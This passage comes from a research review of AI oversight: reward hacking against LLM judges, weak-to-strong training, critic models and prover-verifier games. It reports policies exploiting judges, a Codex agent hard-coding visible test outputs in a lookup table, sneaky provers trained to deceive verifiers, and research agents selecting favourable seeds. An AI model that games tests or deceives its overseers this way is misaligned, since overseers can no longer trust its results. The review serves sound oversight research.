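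The third condition, reinforcement, depends on what else the policy can do. In GRPO, an accepted answer counts for more when the judge rejects most of its group. If the judge accepts a fraction q of a group of eight answers, each accepted answer gets an advantage of √(7(1 − q)/(8q)), which sets how strongly training makes that answer more likely. Vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the answers on hard problems, for an advantage of nearly 1.9, and almost two thirds on easy problems, for an advantage of about 0.7. An undeserved reward therefore had about 2.6 times as much influence on hard problems as on easy ones. Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems with the added patterns and in none on easy ones.

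A trick must also do better than the policy's ordinary answers, or training will make it less common. In one of the runs with a blocked pattern, the researchers expected the policy to exploit text that imitated a system message. The judge accepted this text 30% of the time, but it accepted 26% of the policy's answers overall, so the trick had almost no advantage and never spread.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a model of the training process. It varied the initial share of exploits among the outputs while holding the judge's overall acceptance rate at two thirds. With the largest share, correctness fell from the start. In other cases it fell only later, once raising the acceptance rate meant producing more exploits at the expense of correct answers. The study also constructed three cases with identical acceptance curves. Correctness rose in two of them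 and eventually fell in the third, so a developer who sees only the judge's verdicts can't tell whether training is still improving correctness.

Exposure on the starting policy predicts only which pattern appears first. In six runs of the exploitation experiments, a second pattern became common later, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. Once most outputs in a group use the same trick, an output has to fool the judge even more reliably to stand out. The policy's initial habits therefore seem to matter most early in a run, while the judge's worst faults seem to matter most later, provided that the policy still samples outputs that exploit them. The judge account therefore fits better the longer a run lasts.

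Measuring exposure takes little compute. Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 answers from each starting policy, about 5% of the number in one training run, and tested each pattern on 471 problems with each judge. But the measurement covers only patterns that someone already knows about. All these results come from a single small policy on maths problems, and in most of the runs the researchers had put the patterns there themselves. A larger policy could find patterns that nobody has tested for.

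### What a more capable policy changes

The policy's capability affects the second and third conditions in opposite directions. A more capable policy can produce mistakes that are harder to spot, including some that a weaker one would never write. It also solves more of the same problems correctly, so it gains less from undeserved rewards on them. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the task, and that would explain why experiments on policy size have given mixed results.

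Wang's measurements show the first effect on a small scale. All four judges tested on both policies were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when the larger policy had written them. The AUC of the 3-billion-parameter Llama judge, for instance, was 0.762 with the smaller policy and 0.697 with the larger. So even if the judge itself drives exploitation, a developer has to measure it again on each new policy's outputs. But the judges' lower accuracy on the larger policy's answers didn't make that policy consistently better at exploitation. It took longer than the smaller one to exploit the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge, and whether it was faster against the 7-billion-parameter one depended on the threshold.

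Exploitation may also increase abruptly as capability grows. In 2022, researchers studied reinforcement-learning agents with misspecified rewards, varying their model size, training time, and the precision of their actions and observations. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true one. In some cases, an agent's behaviour changed qualitatively once its capability crossed a threshold, and the true reward fell sharply. These agents predate current language-model training, but thresholds of this kind would limit what anyone can conclude from small policies. As Wang points out, an experiment with two policy sizes can't rule out a threshold.

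*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a later study of models trained on questions about images, found that larger policies exploited a flawed reward less, though the problem persisted at 32 billion parameters. Improving the reward and enlarging the policy together worked better than either change alone, but still left a hacking rate of 11.9%.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found a similar trend among coding agents. Their 30 tasks range from a program that reads a simple data format to a complete operating-system kernel. The overseer is a set of tests that the agent can run as often as it likes. These tests check each required feature separately, while a hidden set checks whether the features work together. The gap between the two pass rates measures exploitation. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but more capable models did better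 on the hidden ones, so their gaps were smaller, though none was zero.

A test suite stays the same when the agent improves, so the gap between the agent's capability and what the tests can detect widens. If this gap alone determined exploitation, the difference between visible and hidden test pass rates should have grown with capability, but it didn't. This doesn't clearly refute the gap explanation, because most of the failures came from poor engineering rather than cheating. One agent's database, for example, handled each type of query separately but couldn't combine them, so it passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Stronger models make fewer mistakes like this, which would shrink the difference in pass rates even if they were just as willing to cheat.

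Deliberate exploits were rare but could be extreme. OpenAI's Codex, asked to write a compiler for the C programming language, stored the correct outputs for the visible test programs in a 2,900-line lookup table. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

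Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap also grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution, though length explained only a fifth of the variation. The parts of a larger program can interact in many more ways, and tests of single features cover a smaller fraction of those interactions. An overseer that is adequate for short tasks may therefore not be enough when a developer gives the same policy longer ones.

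Zhao and colleagues also tried improving the overseer by adding visible tests that combined several features. The gap fell from 35 percentage points to 9 on the database task, rose by 25 points on the C compiler, and hardly changed on several other tasks. The researchers argue that better tests help when an agent can do the work but has had no incentive to, and can backfire when the work is too hard for it.

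## Training a strong model on a weaker model's labels

In weak-to-strong training, a small model, called the weak supervisor, labels a fixed set of examples, and a larger model, called the student, then learns from those labels. The supervisor is used only before the student's training starts. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a policy keeps getting verdicts on new outputs, which is how it finds the overseer's mistakes. The weak supervisor reads each example once, so it can use very little compute, but many of its labels are wrong. The student is useful only if it doesn't copy too many of these errors.

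### Measuring how much a student recovers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the standard experiment at OpenAI:

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on true labels. Its test accuracy is the weak performance.
2. Let it label new examples and fine-tune a large pretrained model on those labels. The large model's accuracy is the weak-to-strong performance.
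3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on true labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling.

The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is then

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

PGR is 0 if the student does no better than its supervisor and 1 if it does as well as it would have if trained on true labels. The third step is only for measurement, since a developer who had the true labels would train on them.

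The table uses results from *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026). The student was always Qwen-14B, and the supervisor was either GPT-2 (a small model from 2019) or the 1.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen. The tasks were science questions (SciQ), yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) and commonsense reading (CosmosQA).

| Task | Supervisor | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
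|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | GPT-2 | 64.7% | 77.9% | 93.4% | 46% |
| SciQ | Qwen-1.8B | 83.8% | 88.1% | 93.4% | 45% |
| BoolQ | GPT-2 | 64.9% | 65.9% | 89.9% | 4% |
| BoolQ | Qwen-1.8B | 78.9% | 80.9% | 89.9% | 18% |
| CosmosQA | GPT-2 | 67.2% | 72.0% | 89.7% | 21% |
| CosmosQA | Qwen-1.8B | 79.1% | 81.4% | 89.7% | 21% |

In the first row, the student gained 13.2 points out of a possible 28.7, which is 46%.

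Performance gap recovered (PGR) can mislead a developer who is choosing a supervisor. On SciQ and CosmosQA, PGR was almost the same with GPT-2 and Qwen-1.8B as supervisors, yet the student was 9 to 10 points more accurate with Qwen-1.8B. On all three tasks, Qwen-1.8B was more accurate than the 14-billion-parameter student trained on GPT-2's labels.

### Language tasks, chess and reward modelling

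Burns and colleagues hoped that students would outperform their supervisors because a large pretrained model has already learned much of what a task requires. The labels mainly have to specify the task, and labels that are usually right may be enough for that.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" tested models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had used roughly ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. Students beat their supervisors in almost every pairing, but the margin depended heavily on the task.

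Language tasks gave the best results. They came from 22 standard datasets, covering subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, each converted to binary classification. Students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered over half. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered more of the gap.

In chess puzzles, where models had to find the best move, PGR could exceed 40% when the supervisor and student were close in size, but it fell as the student grew and was near zero with the smallest supervisors.

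The reward-modelling task is the most relevant to oversight, because the student is an overseer that learns to predict which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred. PGR was usually around 10% and almost never above 20%, even when the gap was small. In his talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) treated this as some evidence that training on human feedback won't scale to models more capable than the people who label their answers. Leike, who worked on the study, also cautioned that people differ from small models, so this is an argument by analogy.

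The researchers then tried to stop students from copying errors. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of w. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes the student's probability toward w. The confidence loss pushes it toward

(1 − α)w + αŝ,

where ŝ is the student's own current answer, rounded to 0 or 1, and α is usually 0.5. If w is 0.3 and the student leans toward "yes", the target is 0.65, so the student can keep disagreeing with the label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. With smaller students it did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

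Lang and colleagues found that the confidence loss could also backfire. On BoolQ, it raised PGR from 18% to 33% with Qwen-1.8B as the supervisor, but with GPT-2 it left the student less accurate than its supervisor, for a PGR of −11%. The loss reinforces the student's current predictions, which is probably a bad idea when the student has learned little from the labels. Lang and colleagues instead trained a classifier to predict which questions the student could already answer, used the student's answers for those, and smoothed the supervisor's labels for the rest. With GPT-2 as the supervisor, this raised PGR from 46% to 65% on SciQ and from 4% to 15% on BoolQ. The classifier needs true labels from another dataset.

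For chess, Burns and colleagues had the smallest model label data for a somewhat larger one, which labelled data for the next, with two intermediate models before the final student. This is the training counterpart of nested oversight. The method raised PGR in chess, especially for the largest students, but it helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all in reward modelling. On those tasks, narrowing the gap between supervisor and student hadn't improved PGR.

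Reward modelling improved when the student first trained on the text of the answers without preference labels. This raised performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 10 to 20 points, but most of the gap remained.

### Why the experiment may flatter real oversight

In this experiment, the weak supervisor stands in for people who oversee a model more capable than themselves. Burns and colleagues give several reasons why the real problem may be harder, and the most important is imitation. A future model trained on human text will be very good at predicting what a person would say. If people label its training data, it could learn to reproduce their judgements, including their mistakes, instead of giving its own best answer.

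The students in the experiment had no comparable practice at predicting small models. Larger students agreed with their supervisor's errors less often than smaller students did, which may have inflated the results. In tests with simulated supervisors, students performed worse when the supervisor's errors were easier to imitate.

The student still copied some of the weak model's errors. When the gap between the two models was wide, the student's true accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen every example once. Stopping training at the peak would have added about 5 points of PGR in reward modelling and 15 on language tasks, but finding the peak requires true labels.

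The students had probably also seen similar tasks during pretraining, in text written by people who could do them well. No such text exists for abilities that people lack, so those abilities may be harder to draw out. As a partial check, the researchers used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise a vision model that had learned from images without labels. The student still did much better than AlexNet.

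Results on open-ended answers are less encouraging than those on classification. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) took students that could already follow instructions and trained them on answers written by weaker models. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student initially averaged 35.2 on two chat benchmarks. Training on a 3-billion-parameter model's answers lowered its score to 23.4, and training with the confidence loss gave 25.3. The paper's own method generates answers by comparing the weak model before and after preference training and favouring the words that preference training made more likely. Training on these answers raised the student's score to 52.7.

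The best methods may also depend on the models and data they were developed on. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published by Anthropic in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents research how a half-billion-parameter model could supervise a 4-billion-parameter one on preferences between chat answers. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

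The agents could request scores on the test set without limit, and some selected random seeds that happened to score well, so 0.97 is probably too high. Their best method also worked on maths and code. But when the researchers adapted another of the top methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect they hadn't drawn out the larger model's own preferences well enough for the method to use.

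### Supervisors closer in size

Burns and colleagues found conflicting evidence on whether a wide gap between supervisor and student is harmful. PGR rose with student size on language tasks but fell in chess. Later studies of the student's final quality are more consistent. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization*, a 7-billion-parameter student improved more with a supervisor of its own size than with one of 1.5 billion parameters. In Lang and colleagues' experiments, students were also more accurate on every task with the larger supervisor.

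Larger students seem to make better use of the same kind of labels. With the contrastive method, going from a 3-billion-parameter supervisor to a 7-billion-parameter student brought a larger improvement than going from 1.5 billion to 3 billion, although the size ratio was about the same. It is therefore better to narrow the gap by enlarging the supervisor than by shrinking the student.

### Why too many labels can remove the gain

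Unlike true labels, weak labels can harm a student if it trains on too many of them. A student large enough to reproduce its supervisor will learn to do so, errors included, if it sees enough weak labels.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, observed this in pretraining. Their student models learned to match the probabilities that a teacher model gave to each possible next token. Students larger than their teachers could outperform them at first, but their loss rose back to the teachers' level as the training data grew toward 512 billion tokens. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) fixed the training data at 50 billion tokens and found that every smaller teacher made an 8-billion-parameter student worse at predicting text like its training data, but the student still improved on unfamiliar text and on other tasks.

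In a linear model with p coefficients, a shortage of labels can help the student. Suppose the teacher has learned somewhat wrong coefficients from noisy data, and the student is trained on the teacher's predictions for m new inputs. If m is at least p, the predictions normally determine every coefficient, and the student copies the teacher exactly. If m is smaller, many sets of coefficients fit the predictions, and the usual training procedure finds the set with the smallest norm. That set keeps the part of the teacher's coefficients that lies in the m directions the inputs cover and drops the rest. The student beats its teacher when the dropped part contains more error than useful signal.

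Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, calculated when that happens. With too few labels the student loses too much signal, and with too many it inherits the teacher's noise. The useful range of m depends on the noise and on how unevenly the inputs vary across directions. It can be a single interval, two separate ones, or everything below p. But when the student has more features than its teacher, the student's width is sometimes the limiting factor, and in those cases more labels help.

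A student can also improve faster than its teacher as data grows. In many models, error falls as n^(−γ), where n is the number of examples. Multiplying the data by 100 cuts the error by a factor of 3.2 if γ is 0.25, and by a factor of 10 if γ is 0.5. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, worked out when a student has a larger γ than its teacher. Their models combine fixed random functions of the input, with a penalty on large coefficients. The answer depends on what is wrong with the teacher:

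- If the teacher is optimally tuned, the student can't improve on its γ.
- If the teacher is badly tuned and its error comes mainly from fitting noise, a student of the right size and with the right penalty always can.
- If the teacher is badly tuned and its error comes mainly from being too rigid, the student can in some cases.

In some settings, the student improves at the best possible rate even though more data doesn't help the teacher. So a large weak-to-strong gain may partly reflect a badly tuned supervisor, and tuning the supervisor takes little compute. The models in this theory have no pretraining, though, and Burns and colleagues think pretraining is the main reason their students did well. The theory shows that other causes are possible, but not how much of the gain in language models they explain.

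The practical advice for language models is to limit training on weak labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also recommends this on theoretical grounds. Nobody has a reliable way to find the right amount of training without some true labels.

### Choosing a supervisor by what the student inherits

Li and Cai (2026) prove in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that choosing between supervisors by accuracy can go badly wrong. In their main case, the student can represent only certain patterns. It inherits any of the supervisor's errors that fit those patterns and filters out the rest. The student's squared error is therefore the inherited part plus a fixed amount for the true patterns it can't represent.

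In one example, the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in the first and 6 in the second. These numbers are consistent with a supervisor error made up of a large component of 4 and a small one of 1, plus a fixed error of 2 for the student. A student that inherits only the small component has an error of 2 + 1 = 3, while one that inherits only the large component has an error of 2 + 4 = 6, which is worse than its supervisors. A developer who picks the most accurate supervisor could therefore reject one whose mistakes are large but harmless to the student.

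No amount of unlabelled data can settle the choice. Li and Cai construct a case where training on a supervisor's labels could either lower the error by 3 or raise it by 1, and a developer can't tell which without true labels. A few true labels can resolve this. The number needed depends on how many supervisors are being compared and how much their students differ, but not on the size of the student's representation.

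These results apply to squared error and to students whose predictions depend linearly on their training labels. A fully fine-tuned language model doesn't depend on its labels linearly, but the practical lesson probably still holds. A good use for a small set of true labels is to test the students that different supervisors produce.

The amount of data a supervisor can supply also matters. *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (2024) compared smaller, weaker models with larger, stronger ones as sources of worked solutions for training on reasoning tasks. With the same compute for sampling, the smaller model produced more solutions, which covered more problems and were more varied. Models fine-tuned on these solutions consistently did better than those fine-tuned on the larger model's.

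### What the labels cost

Suppose a 1-billion-parameter supervisor labels 100,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each, and an 8-billion-parameter student trains on them once. By the operation counts used earlier, labelling takes 2 × 10¹⁷ operations and training the student takes 4.8 × 10¹⁸, so the overseer share is 4%. If the supervisor first trains on equally many examples with true labels, the share rises to 14%. Qwen-1.8B and Qwen-14B have nearly the same size ratio, so the overseer share was of that order when Lang and colleagues' student gained 9 to 15 points of accuracy over GPT-2's labels.

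The 4% share is higher than the 3% for a live reward model of the same size in the earlier table, but the fixed set requires less scoring in total. A reinforcement learning run of 1,000 steps with 2,048 answers per step scores about 2 million answers, twenty times as many as in the fixed set. The developer can also store the labels and reuse them for further passes or other students without running the supervisor again.

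Intermediate supervisors take a lot of compute by comparison. Going from a 1-billion-parameter supervisor to an 8-billion-parameter student through models with 2 and 4 billion parameters takes almost twice as much compute as going directly, if each step uses the same number of examples.

Busbridge and colleagues make a similar distinction for pretraining. Learning from an existing teacher could beat ordinary training up to a certain budget, but ordinary training always did better when the budget had to cover training a teacher for a single student. That comparison assumes that the correct answers are already available, as they are in next-token prediction. A developer who needs a weak supervisor usually doesn't have those answers, but it still helps to have a supervisor already or to use one for several students.

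A weak supervisor's labels take little compute to produce, but every student trained on them also learns from their errors, and each further pass over the dataset reinforces those errors. More labels from the same supervisor would contain the same kinds of error. The developer can only fix this by filtering the labels, as Lang and colleagues did, or by spending more of the budget on better ones.

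### Fixed labels and live scores

When a student trains on fixed labels, the supervisor's errors affect it only through the mislabeled examples. A policy trained against a live score can reach other errors, because the supervisor scores new outputs that the policy produces during training. The supervisor's error rate on a fixed dataset may therefore differ from its error rate on the policy's outputs.

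Suppose an overseer gives its highest score to one kind of bad answer, which makes up 1% of a policy's answers. In a fixed dataset of the policy's answers, 1% of the labels are then wrong, and a student trained on them may well learn to ignore the errors. In best-of-n sampling with 100 samples, there is a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, chance that at least one of these bad answers appears, in which case the overseer selects one. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse, because each reward makes the policy more likely to produce such answers.

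High recovery in weak-to-strong training is therefore weak evidence that the resulting model will be safe to optimize against. In the reward-modelling experiments, Burns and colleagues measured how often the student predicted human preferences correctly, but they didn't train any policy against it, and they list the effect of doing so as an open question. Earlier comparisons showed that judges' accuracy on fixed pairs was a poor guide to how they held up in training, and there is little reason to expect reward models trained on weak labels to be different.

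Label errors seem to become faults that a policy can exploit. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) used reward models to pick the best of several answers, as Coste and colleagues had done. Exploitation was worse when a quarter of the training labels were wrong, and when the reward models were trained on fewer examples. A weak supervisor's errors could do more damage than random ones because they follow patterns that a reward model can learn and a policy can then exploit.

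Even a PGR of 1 wouldn't prevent a policy from exploiting the student, because the student would only be as accurate as a reward model trained on true labels, and policies exploit such models too. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that a reward model can generalize badly from labels that are all correct. Policies exploited Gao and colleagues' reward models even though the gold model's labels were correct by definition.

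Weak-to-strong training could still help with live oversight. It would let a developer train a large reward model without labels from an equally capable source, and larger reward models take longer to exploit. But the large model would then have to score every answer, and getting its training labels from a small model would not reduce the compute that scoring takes.

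## Critique models that help a judge find errors

A developer can help the existing judge find errors instead of moving to a larger one. A critique model reads a question and the policy's answer and writes down possible flaws. The judge, which may be another model or a person, reads the critique along with the answer before deciding.

A critique model may be a better use of compute than a larger judge, because checking a stated flaw is often easier than finding it. In a logic puzzle with 100 conditions that must all hold, even a larger judge without a critic may have to test every condition to find a broken one. If a critic names a condition, the judge only has to test that one.

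*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) defines a critique as a claim together with a witness, which is evidence such as a counterexample or a failing test. The critique is valid if a given verifier, working within a fixed budget, upholds the claim. So the judge has to be able to check the witness, which may take much less ability than doing the original task. A valid critique shows that an answer is flawed, but if the critic finds nothing, it may have missed a flaw.

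### How critique quality grew with model size

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, ran the first scaling study of critics at OpenAI. The main task was summarising one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. They fine-tuned each model on human examples of several tasks at once, including writing summaries, recognising flawed ones and writing critiques, so the same model was both policy and critic.

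People who saw eight critiques from the best model found about 50% more flaws in summaries than people working alone, and took only slightly longer. To check that assisted readers weren't just accepting bad suggestions, the researchers had other people write misleading summaries with a deliberate flaw. Assisted readers found that flaw 45% of the time and unassisted readers 27%. The writers of those summaries considered 71% of the assisted readers' critiques valid, and 73% of the unassisted readers' critiques.

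The researchers compared five models of different sizes. Larger models wrote better summaries, and the flaws that remained were harder to critique. Labelers found no flaws in over 30% of the best model's summaries, compared with less than 15% of the worst model's. Even so, larger models more often wrote a helpful critique of their own flawed summaries, so on this task, scaling the critic along with the policy more than offset the added difficulty.

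The trend was less consistent on four synthetic tasks, and Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to consider it fundamental. They also didn't know whether it would hold under reinforcement learning, which can reward a policy for writing flaws that its critic misses.

They then asked whether models explain all the flaws they can recognise. They compared three measurements:

- Generation is the average quality of a single answer.
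- Discrimination is the quality of the better of two answers, as chosen by the model's own estimate of whether each has flaws.
- Critique is the quality of the better of two answers when the model writes a critique of each, a person rates how valid and severe the critiques are, and the answer with the milder one wins.

When a model is better at discrimination than critique, it can recognise flawed answers that it can't explain to a person. A judge that relies on the model's critiques may then miss some of the flaws the model could detect. This gap appeared on summaries, where it stayed about the same at every model size, and on logic puzzles, but critique did better on addition and reading comprehension. Part of the gap may be harmless, because a model can also guess that an answer is poor from irrelevant clues, such as the writing style of a careless labeler.

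### Critics for code

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained critics with human feedback in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Their critic, CriticGPT, started from the same GPT-4 checkpoint as the ChatGPT models they compared it with.

Training a critic is hard when nobody knows which bugs it should have found. The researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to describe each one as if they had caught it in a review. The contractors also had to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. Contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train the critic with PPO. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse, probably because people agreed less often about which critique was better.

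Reviewers preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on naturally occurring bugs and more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs. The human critics were experienced contractors who spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code.

CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training examples that a first contractor had rated "flawless", most of which weren't code. When it reported a problem, a second contractor agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without a critique, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to 6% of the flawless-rated answers. The two figures aren't quite comparable because the critic had picked out the suspicious examples, though that selection is itself useful.

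Critics that caught more real bugs also reported more that didn't exist. The researchers controlled this tradeoff with a search at inference time. The critic writes four possible comments on a passage of the code, the reward model picks the best two, and the critic continues from each. After four rounds, the search has 28 candidate critiques. It returns the one with the highest total of reward score plus a bonus for each passage criticised. With a larger bonus, the critic finds more real bugs but also reports more invented ones.

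Nobody knows which setting would produce the best policy. To find out, a developer would have to collect labels and train a policy separately for each setting, which McAleese and colleagues considered too expensive. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, so a person can filter out some of its mistakes.

Training the critic took far less compute than enlarging it would have. By a rough extrapolation, an ordinary ChatGPT model would have needed about 30 times as much pretraining compute to catch as many inserted bugs as CriticGPT did without the search. If parameters and training data grow in proportion, that model would have about 5.5 times as many parameters and use about 5.5 times as many operations per critique. This estimate covers only inserted bugs, the kind CriticGPT trained on. On natural bugs, CriticGPT without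 the search was sometimes less thorough than ChatGPT.

### Rewarding a critic for what its critiques achieve

In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a critic using test results instead of human rankings of critiques. The policy wrote a program, the critic commented on it, and the policy revised it. The critic received a reward if the revision passed the tests. The policy and critic started as the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the policy stayed fixed.

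The table shows the effect of one critique on programming contest problems. Before any critique, 7.88% of the programs were correct. The two middle columns are calculated from the rates in the paper.

| Critic | Wrong programs fixed | Correct programs broken | Correct after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.5% | 23% | 8.36% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 3.8% | 38% | 8.36% |
| Reinforcement learning | 5.1% | 11% | 11.76% |

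Supervised fine-tuning made the critic better at telling right programs from wrong ones, raising its F1 score from 61 to 69. The pass rate didn't improve, though, because the critic's advice broke so many correct programs. Reinforcement learning hardly changed the F1 score but made the advice better. So a critic's ability to recognise errors and its ability to write useful critiques can improve separately, as Saunders and colleagues' measurements also suggest.

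A second critique raised the pass rate to 14.18%, and a third raised it to 15.15%. If each round had fixed and broken programs at the first round's rates, the pass rate after three rounds would have been about 18%. The shortfall probably means the remaining problems were harder. The same critic also raised the pass rate of GPT-4o, a stronger model, by up to 23.5% in relative terms.

*Critique-RL* (2025) compared training a critic with training the policy directly. A fixed policy that revised a single answer after a critique did better than a majority vote over 12 answers from a policy trained with reinforcement learning. The first method generates three texts per question (an answer, a critique and a revision), compared with 12 for the second.

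*CriticSearch* (2025) used critics to score each step a search agent took. Policies with 3 and 7 billion parameters learned better from a 30-billion-parameter critic than from critics of their own size. The larger critic is a mixture of experts with about 3 billion active parameters, so it takes roughly as many operations per token as the 3-billion-parameter critic and fewer than the 7-billion-parameter one. It also belongs to a newer generation of Qwen models, which may explain some of its advantage.

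More reasoning also seems to help critics. In *Counsel* (2026), people graded critiques of agents' work, and a judge raised fewer mistaken or badly argued objections with high reasoning effort than with low effort.

Many tasks have no tests to decide whether a revision is better. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) uses a judge instead and compares three rewards for the critic. The first is the judge's rating of the critique alone, which may favor good-sounding advice that doesn't help. The second is the judge's rating of the improvement in the answer, which also credits the critic for changes unrelated to its advice. The third considers both. All three add another model's compute to the critic's training. *EnGRICH* (2026) draws evaluation criteria from human-written critiques and uses them to train a judge that writes its own critiques. The model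 that scores the judge's critiques runs only during training, so it adds no compute in deployment.

### Training the policy to write checkable answers

A developer can also spend compute on the policy to make its answers easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a policy, called the prover, to write maths solutions that a much smaller verifier could judge correctly.

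The prover plays one of two roles, and in both it is rewarded for solutions that the verifier accepts as correct. The solutions must actually be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the sneaky role. After each round, the researchers train a new verifier on solutions that include the latest deceptive ones, so earlier deceptions stop working and the prover has to find subtler ones.

In the main experiment, the verifier used a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Results were similar with up to about a sixtieth, but training became unstable with a ten-thousandth. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to follow, and the verifier didn't become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, though they may also have tuned the training poorly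 for that size. Within the workable range, larger verifiers were harder to exploit. A verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute withstood every attack after the first round, while one with a thousandth remained vulnerable to some attacks until the fifth.

In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was right. When the prover had trained only for correct answers, its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and people made nearly twice as many errors judging them as judging less optimized solutions. When the helpful prover had trained with the verifier, people judged its solutions about as accurately as they judged the starting model's.

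This gave the prover only about half of the accuracy gain it would have got from training only for correctness. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put its accuracy on grade-school maths at 60%, compared with 80% for correctness-only training. To avoid the loss, they trained one model to solve problems and another to rewrite its solutions for the verifier. With 7-billion-parameter models and a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier, accuracy was 57.0% before rewriting and 56.9% after, while their version of the original method reached 22.3%. They didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

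These methods reduce the compute needed for oversight but use more policy compute. A thousandfold difference in pretraining compute corresponds to about a 32-fold difference in size, again if parameters and data grow in proportion. A verifier that small takes less than 1% of the compute in training, by the earlier operation counts, and about 3% in deployment. But Kirchner and colleagues restarted the prover from its original weights every round, so five rounds take about five times the policy compute of one. Kim and Lee's second model must read each solution and write a new one, which can triple the compute for generating an answer.

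The prover's training also needs known correct answers. When Kirchner and colleagues removed them and rewarded the prover only for the verifier's approval, the prover generally took longer to exploit the verifier after each retraining. But a small pilot study with design flaws found no significant change in how well people judged the solutions.

### When help misleads the judge

A critic can mislead a judge by missing an error or by inventing one. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), critics endorsed wrong answers more often than they made up objections to right ones. In 85 to 100% of the mistaken endorsements, the critic had accepted the answer's framing of the problem without checking it. A policy can also use critiques to revise its answers, and *CompassJudger-2* (2025) found that critiques from RISE-Judge, a 7-billion-parameter judge, often made the revised answers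 worse, while critiques from the paper's own judge improved every policy tested.

Even useful information may not help a judge who already expects the model to be right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this with questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the model was right most of the time. In the first study, 192 people questioned the model before answering, and 71% of their answers were correct, compared with the 75% they would have achieved by always accepting the model's answer. Showing people the model's arguments for both possible answers didn't improve accuracy overall, but it helped when the model was wrong.

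In the second study, 106 people read the model's answer and researched each question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list of points to investigate that the same model had written. Those with the list got 73% right, compared with 74% for those without it. Both groups became more confident in the model's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Ten people who worked without any AI also averaged 73%.

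The lists suggested what to check without naming an error, so they weren't critiques in the usual sense. Experts also thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to help. The study is therefore better evidence of how hard it is to correct a judge's first impression than of how well a good critic would work.

Model judges have a similar weakness. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave judges tools to run code, query databases and inspect an agent's work. They then added a note saying that an expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict to the judge's. After seeing the note, judges reversed up to 40% of their correct verdicts. In 67 to 75% of these reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge had investigated and reached the right conclusion, then deferred to the note. The Claude judges changed their verdicts somewhat more often when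 they had investigated for longer, while the two open-weight judges did so less often.

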